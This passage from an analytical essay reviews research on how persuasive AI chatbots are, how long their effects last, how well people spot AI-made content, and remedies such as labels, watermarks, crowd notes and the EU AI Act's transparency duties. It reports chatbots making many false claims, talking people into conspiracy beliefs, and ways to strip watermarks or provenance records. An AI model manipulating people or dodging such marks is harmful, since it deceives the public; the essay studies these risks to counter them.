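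The estimate of 0.43 points measures what prior data about a person add to what that person reveals in the conversation anyway. A chatbot without such data still responds to the person's objections, which is a kind of tailoring. If "personalisation" includes this, the comment's conjecture looks much stronger.

### Conversation

In the same experiments, a chat with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, so participants probably read much more than 200 words, which may explain some of the gain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear gain from interaction.

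Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the participant's moral values, which is closer to what people fear from microtargeting, was less effective than the simple instruction.

The models' claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when they told it to argue with information. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a Llama model instructed to make things up made more of them and was no more convincing. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Disinformation remains a concern, though, because such errors don't put a propagandist at a disadvantage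 either.

The newest results leave little doubt that AI can be more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

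The researchers then made the AI write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

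A small model can write persuasive replies if another model chooses among them. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The state agencies that most worried Feuerriegel could run the Llama model on their own machines, but to avoid relying on OpenAI, they would also have to train an open model to choose the replies.

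Most of these experiments tested ordinary policy arguments, though, and persuading people of a false story is a different task. Chatbots can evidently do that too, since the 2026 paper cites experiments in which they talked people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

### From the survey to the world outside

These effects fade. A month after the 2025 chats with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Chen and colleagues found 57% left after five weeks in an experiment on immigration policy. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from their contest with the experts, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. A lasting shift of about two points from a single chat is remarkable, but it is only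 about a seventh of the initial effect that makes headlines.

Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on a separate website, using their own names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the chats raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

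Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. They had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the number of signatures varied little across the eight, so they could easily have missed a real link. They also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. This finding may matter more for propaganda, because an influence operation that wants to draw a crowd or generate many complaints may not need to change anyone's mind.

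In the contest with human experts, AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, measured against a control group. However, participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, and four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. Signing a petition is a small commitment too. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on voting.

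All these participants were paid and sat through the conversation. Chen and colleagues treat persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments measure only the second. In their own experiment, with 10,417 participants, Claude chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

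Chen and colleagues then simulated the cost of getting voters to pay attention. They estimated $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by chatbot, against $100 by traditional methods, but judged the traditional methods much easier to scale up. The bottleneck objection is strongest for long conversations, because people scrolling through a feed can leave whenever they like. If one voter in a thousand has a chat that moves them 12.9 points, the average opinion in the electorate shifts by about a hundredth of a point. Hardly anyone answered the Iranian operators' comments, so those operators never got as far as a conversation. The 2026 paper cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, so it is important to monitor how many people are exposed to them.

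The experiments also usually present only one side's messages. Experiments before real elections are a partial exception, because their participants were hearing from both sides every day. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one series in which short chats moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

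An opponent can also make a chatbot less persuasive by discrediting it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they had reason to think it was politically biased. That defence works against a chatbot with a known name. A covert operation would present its chatbot as an ordinary person with no known allegiance, so people would first have to realise that it was a chatbot.

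## Recognising AI-made content and limiting its effects

Feuerriegel and co-authors distinguish two kinds of cues that people use to judge online content. Endogenous cues are in the content itself, such as correct grammar or consistent lighting. Exogenous cues come from outside it, such as its source, a watermark or the range of people who read it. Generative AI can now get grammar and lighting right, so they conclude that people and platforms should rely more on exogenous cues, provided these are transparent and hard to game.

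The argument depends mostly on that proviso. AI's ability to fake endogenous cues does not make exogenous cues any more reliable, and some exogenous cues are quite easy to fake.

A fake news site such as DC Weekly forges the source, the most familiar cue for judging an article. A language model can write a byline and an author's biography as easily as the article itself. A reputation takes longer to build, but a campaign can use a real outlet's reputation by placing articles there. Real outlets ran the Iranian operators' articles, so a reader who checked only the outlet would have missed the deception.

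Likes and follower counts are exogenous cues too, and campaigns buy them. A high count is good evidence only if the accounts belong to different people who made up their own minds, and a reader cannot check that. AI makes this cue less reliable, because operators can vary the wording of paid posts until they look independent.

Watermarks have a different weakness, since a propagandist can use a model that doesn't add them. So although a watermark is good evidence that AI made an item, its absence is hardly evidence that AI didn't.

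With provenance data, honest users instead have to document their own content. The C2PA standard attaches a cryptographically signed record of how a file was captured and edited, so a photographer can show that a picture is real. But Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* that re-recording the material or stripping the metadata defeats the system, and that it depends on broad adoption by camera makers and platforms. Until the standard is widely adopted, most genuine pictures will also lack the record.

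### How well people recognise AI content

The comment cites an experiment by Spitale and colleagues (2023) that tested whether people can tell when a text was written by AI and when it is false. According to a summary by Williams and colleagues, 697 people in five English-speaking countries read true and false tweets, some written by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3. They could not tell the GPT-3 tweets from those by real users. Their score for recognising false tweets was 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had.

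The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.0032) but small, and participants recognised most of GPT-3's false tweets as false too. They also judged true tweets more quickly and accurately when GPT-3 had written them, according to Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. GPT-3's tweets seem to have been clearer, whether true or false.

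Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,438 judgements from 504 people for *Interrupting the Chain*. Participants read news fragments written by humans and seven language models, and used sliders to rate how likely each fragment was to be machine-written and how likely it was to be fake. They correctly identified 58.4% of the AI content and 68.1% of the fake content, where guessing would give 50%. People who were more familiar with fake news were more inclined to think a fragment was machine-written (a correlation of 0.20), but they were hardly any more accurate.

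The exact percentages deserve some caution. Loth and colleagues also report that participants recognised 58.6% of the false AI-generated items and 44.6% of the true ones as AI-made, which is hard to reconcile with 58.4% overall unless nearly all the AI items were false. Accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% in people's first ten judgements to 60.9% in judgements 21 to 30, and they suggest that large volumes of content may tire readers. But participants made fewer than five judgements each on average, so the later figure comes from the small minority who made more than 20. Loth and colleagues call this result exploratory.

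Other research mostly finds that people are poor at recognising AI-generated content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, which yielded 34 estimates of accuracy. Accuracy was clearly better than chance in all three estimates for voices, three of seven for images, and only two of 24 for text. In one of the image studies, people identified 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev, so a single new tool can make an old visual cue useless.

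This tally probably slightly understates how well people recognise AI-made content. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, and 12 of the 30 studies had fewer than 25 raters. One of these had two raters, who recognised AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the tally does not count their result as clearly better than chance. Practised readers of a narrow kind of text may do much better than the public.

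A warning can also help people recognise AI. In a study of 21 women, those who were warned that their chat partner might be an AI were right about their partner 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned. The sample is tiny, but the result is relevant to covert chatbots, whose targets get no warning.

Material made for influence operations is no easier to spot. Williams and colleagues also tested their AI-written election disinformation on 2,340 people. For almost every model released since 2022, participants failed to recognise the text as AI-written more than half the time. They judged the output of two models to be human more often than they did the human-written material.

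The comment was right that people find it hard to recognise AI-generated content. But they are considerably better at recognising falsehoods, which matters more for the risk of deception it raised.

### Labels, watermarks and source badges

If people can't see that AI made something, a platform could tell them. Feuerriegel and co-authors asked for causal evidence on such remedies, and Spearing and colleagues provide some. The first of their two experiments involved 603 Americans. Most read a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written the article, but some readers saw it credited to ChatGPT and others to "Alex Kennedy". A control group read about a retiring radio host.

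Both versions of the article made readers agree more with its claims, for example that lower taxes on high earners would benefit all of society. The version credited to ChatGPT was no less influential than the other, and adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes made no difference. A second experiment with 620 people used an article full of invented experts and statistics, and the byline again had no significant effect.

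Spearing and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when a label attributed them to AI. These results are compatible. Labels may work best when people read very little of the content, because someone who sees only a headline has little other information to judge it by, while someone who has read several hundred words of argument can judge the argument.

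The bigger problem is that the labels lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, making readers more sceptical in general without helping them tell true from false. Honest publishers also use AI. Williams and colleagues cite a study which found that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of AI-written articles rose by 57.3% on mainstream news sites and by 474% on disinformation sites. AI authorship is at best a weak warning sign, because it becomes less informative as more reliable outlets use the tools.

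A source badge, which shows readers how trustworthy an outlet is, avoids this problem because it is based on the publisher's record. But someone has to award the badges, and readers have to trust whoever does and notice when a badge is missing. The readers in Spearing and colleagues' study had no reason to trust Alex Kennedy, but the article still swayed them, so an unknown source may not put people off by itself.

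### Crowd notes and ranking

Community Notes come closer to meeting the comment's proviso than simple counts of likes do. Raters with differing views have to endorse a note, so someone using bought accounts to get one approved needs accounts with convincingly different rating records, not just a large number of similar ones. AI makes this somewhat easier, because language models can imitate people of any political leaning, but each account still has to build up a history of ratings.

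Drolsbach and colleagues' data cannot show whether notes limit the effect of AI fakes, because the data include no comparison group of posts without notes. One advantage of notes is that their writers can refute a false claim without knowing that AI wrote it.

Another proposal in the comment is that platforms rank content higher when its readers are politically diverse. The idea is that partisans disagree about a great deal, so content that attracts several camps is less likely to be propaganda for one of them. This would probably lower the ranking of a site that only flatters its own side, but it would do little against the picture of Pope Francis, which people of any party could enjoy. It could also penalise an accurate outlet with a one-sided readership.

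Ranking also exposes a tension within the proviso. A platform has to infer its users' politics from their behaviour, which a campaign can fake. Publishing the rule would show campaigns what to fake, but keeping it secret would prevent outsiders from checking whether it is fair. A good rule would have to be hard to satisfy dishonestly even for someone who knows it, and requiring raters to differ is at least a step in that direction.

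### Media literacy, inoculation and corrections

Loth and colleagues' results partly support the doubts raised in the comment about media literacy training, since more suspicious readers were hardly any better at judging. Media literacy training also has trouble reaching the people who need it. A third of respondents to the expert survey said that public-awareness tools mainly reach people who are already confident with technology.

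Inoculation means warning people about a deception, and explaining how it works, before they meet it. Spearing and colleagues had some participants read a passage about AI's biases and its tendency to invent evidence before they read an article. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. After the article, some participants in the second experiment read a 77-word debunking, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed common criticisms of the theory. The debunking did reduce the article's influence, but only participants who got both it and the warning were statistically indistinguishable from the control group.

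Debunking had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and inoculation 0.25, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.41), so these results are not enough to conclude that only debunking works. The inoculation was also unusual because it only discredited the source, whereas most teach people to recognise misleading techniques. A reader who distrusts ChatGPT may still not know what is wrong with an argument about taxes.

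The debunking may also have been less effective than it looked. The study measured agreement with claims about economic policy, and the debunking included ordinary arguments against that policy, so part of its effect may have come from persuading participants against the policy. Participants answered after a one-minute word puzzle, so it is unclear how long any of these effects last.

A language model could write a 77-word correction in seconds, and the experiments that von Sikorski and Hameleers describe suggest that readers would accept it. But the correction may be inaccurate, and one with as many errors as Hackenburg and colleagues found in their chatbots' arguments would itself spread misinformation. So someone still has to check the corrections, which takes much longer than generating them. Readers must also trust the source of a correction, as the experiment with a supposedly biased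 ChatGPT suggests.

### The EU's transparency rules

Feuerriegel and his co-authors doubted that laws would bind malicious actors. The European Union now imposes transparency obligations for certain AI systems under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which obligations fall on providers and which on deployers. A "provider" is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" is whoever uses one professionally. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

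| Duty | Who has it | Exception that matters for disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way | Provider | Open-source models released on their own, not as part of a system |
| Visibly label deepfakes | Deployer | Private individuals, even if they post the deepfake on social media |
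| Visibly label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. An amending law that took effect in late July gave systems already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That extra time ran out on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so it is much too early to measure the marks' effect.

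A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to the European Commission (2026), it had 266 signatories by 18 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. The Commission says the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs, but companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply.

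*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said future Claude models will watermark their text. The watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words, and a detector then estimates how likely it is that the model helped write the text. The mark is invisible and does not identify the user. Because the shift can harm the quality of very short texts, the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. If shorter texts go unmarked, the rule will miss most of the posts and comments that influence operations generate. The rule should work better for images, which have no such limit.

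The law is hard to enforce against foreign propagandists, although the European Commission says it covers anyone abroad who posts deepfakes on the open internet, unless they are acting privately. A foreign state agency will not label its own fakes, and an EU authority can hardly fine it. The exception for reviewed text is also easy to abuse, because a site like DC Weekly could name a fictitious editor and claim they had checked everything. Platforms that only host content have no duty under Article 50 to keep the marks or show them to users, although the Commission strongly encourages it.

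The comment's doubt therefore seems justified for determined actors, but the law can do more about careless ones than the comment suggests. The law requires the company that makes the tool to mark its output, so a propagandist who uses a mainstream image generator will produce marked pictures without having to cooperate. Many of the campaigns that OpenAI found this year used ChatGPT even though other models were available. Such operators can remove the marks or switch to an open model, but some won't bother, and a platform that checks for marks could catch them.

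### Disagreement among experts

Specialists disagree on which remedy should come first. For *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth and colleagues contacted 454 people who work on the subject and received 54 valid replies. When respondents ranked five remedies, 30% put government regulation first and 15% put it last. Media literacy divided them more evenly, with 26% putting it first and 24% last. The remedies' average ranks ran from 2.98 to 3.28, and complete disagreement would give each an average of 3.

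The same people rated all five remedies as fairly effective, with average scores on a seven-point scale ranging from 4.57 for technical detection to 5.24 for regulation. They disagreed much more about priorities than about whether each remedy is worth having. However, these are opinions, mostly from Europe and North America, and none of the respondents worked in Africa or Latin America. The survey also did not cover inoculation, crowd notes or ranking.

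Even the low score for detection tools is less reliable than it looks. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) covers the first 21 replies, in which these tools averaged only about 3.4, and argues from this that technical detection is failing. If the 54 replies include those 21, as the dates suggest, the other 33 respondents must have given detection about 5.3 on average, which is higher than the full sample's average for regulation.
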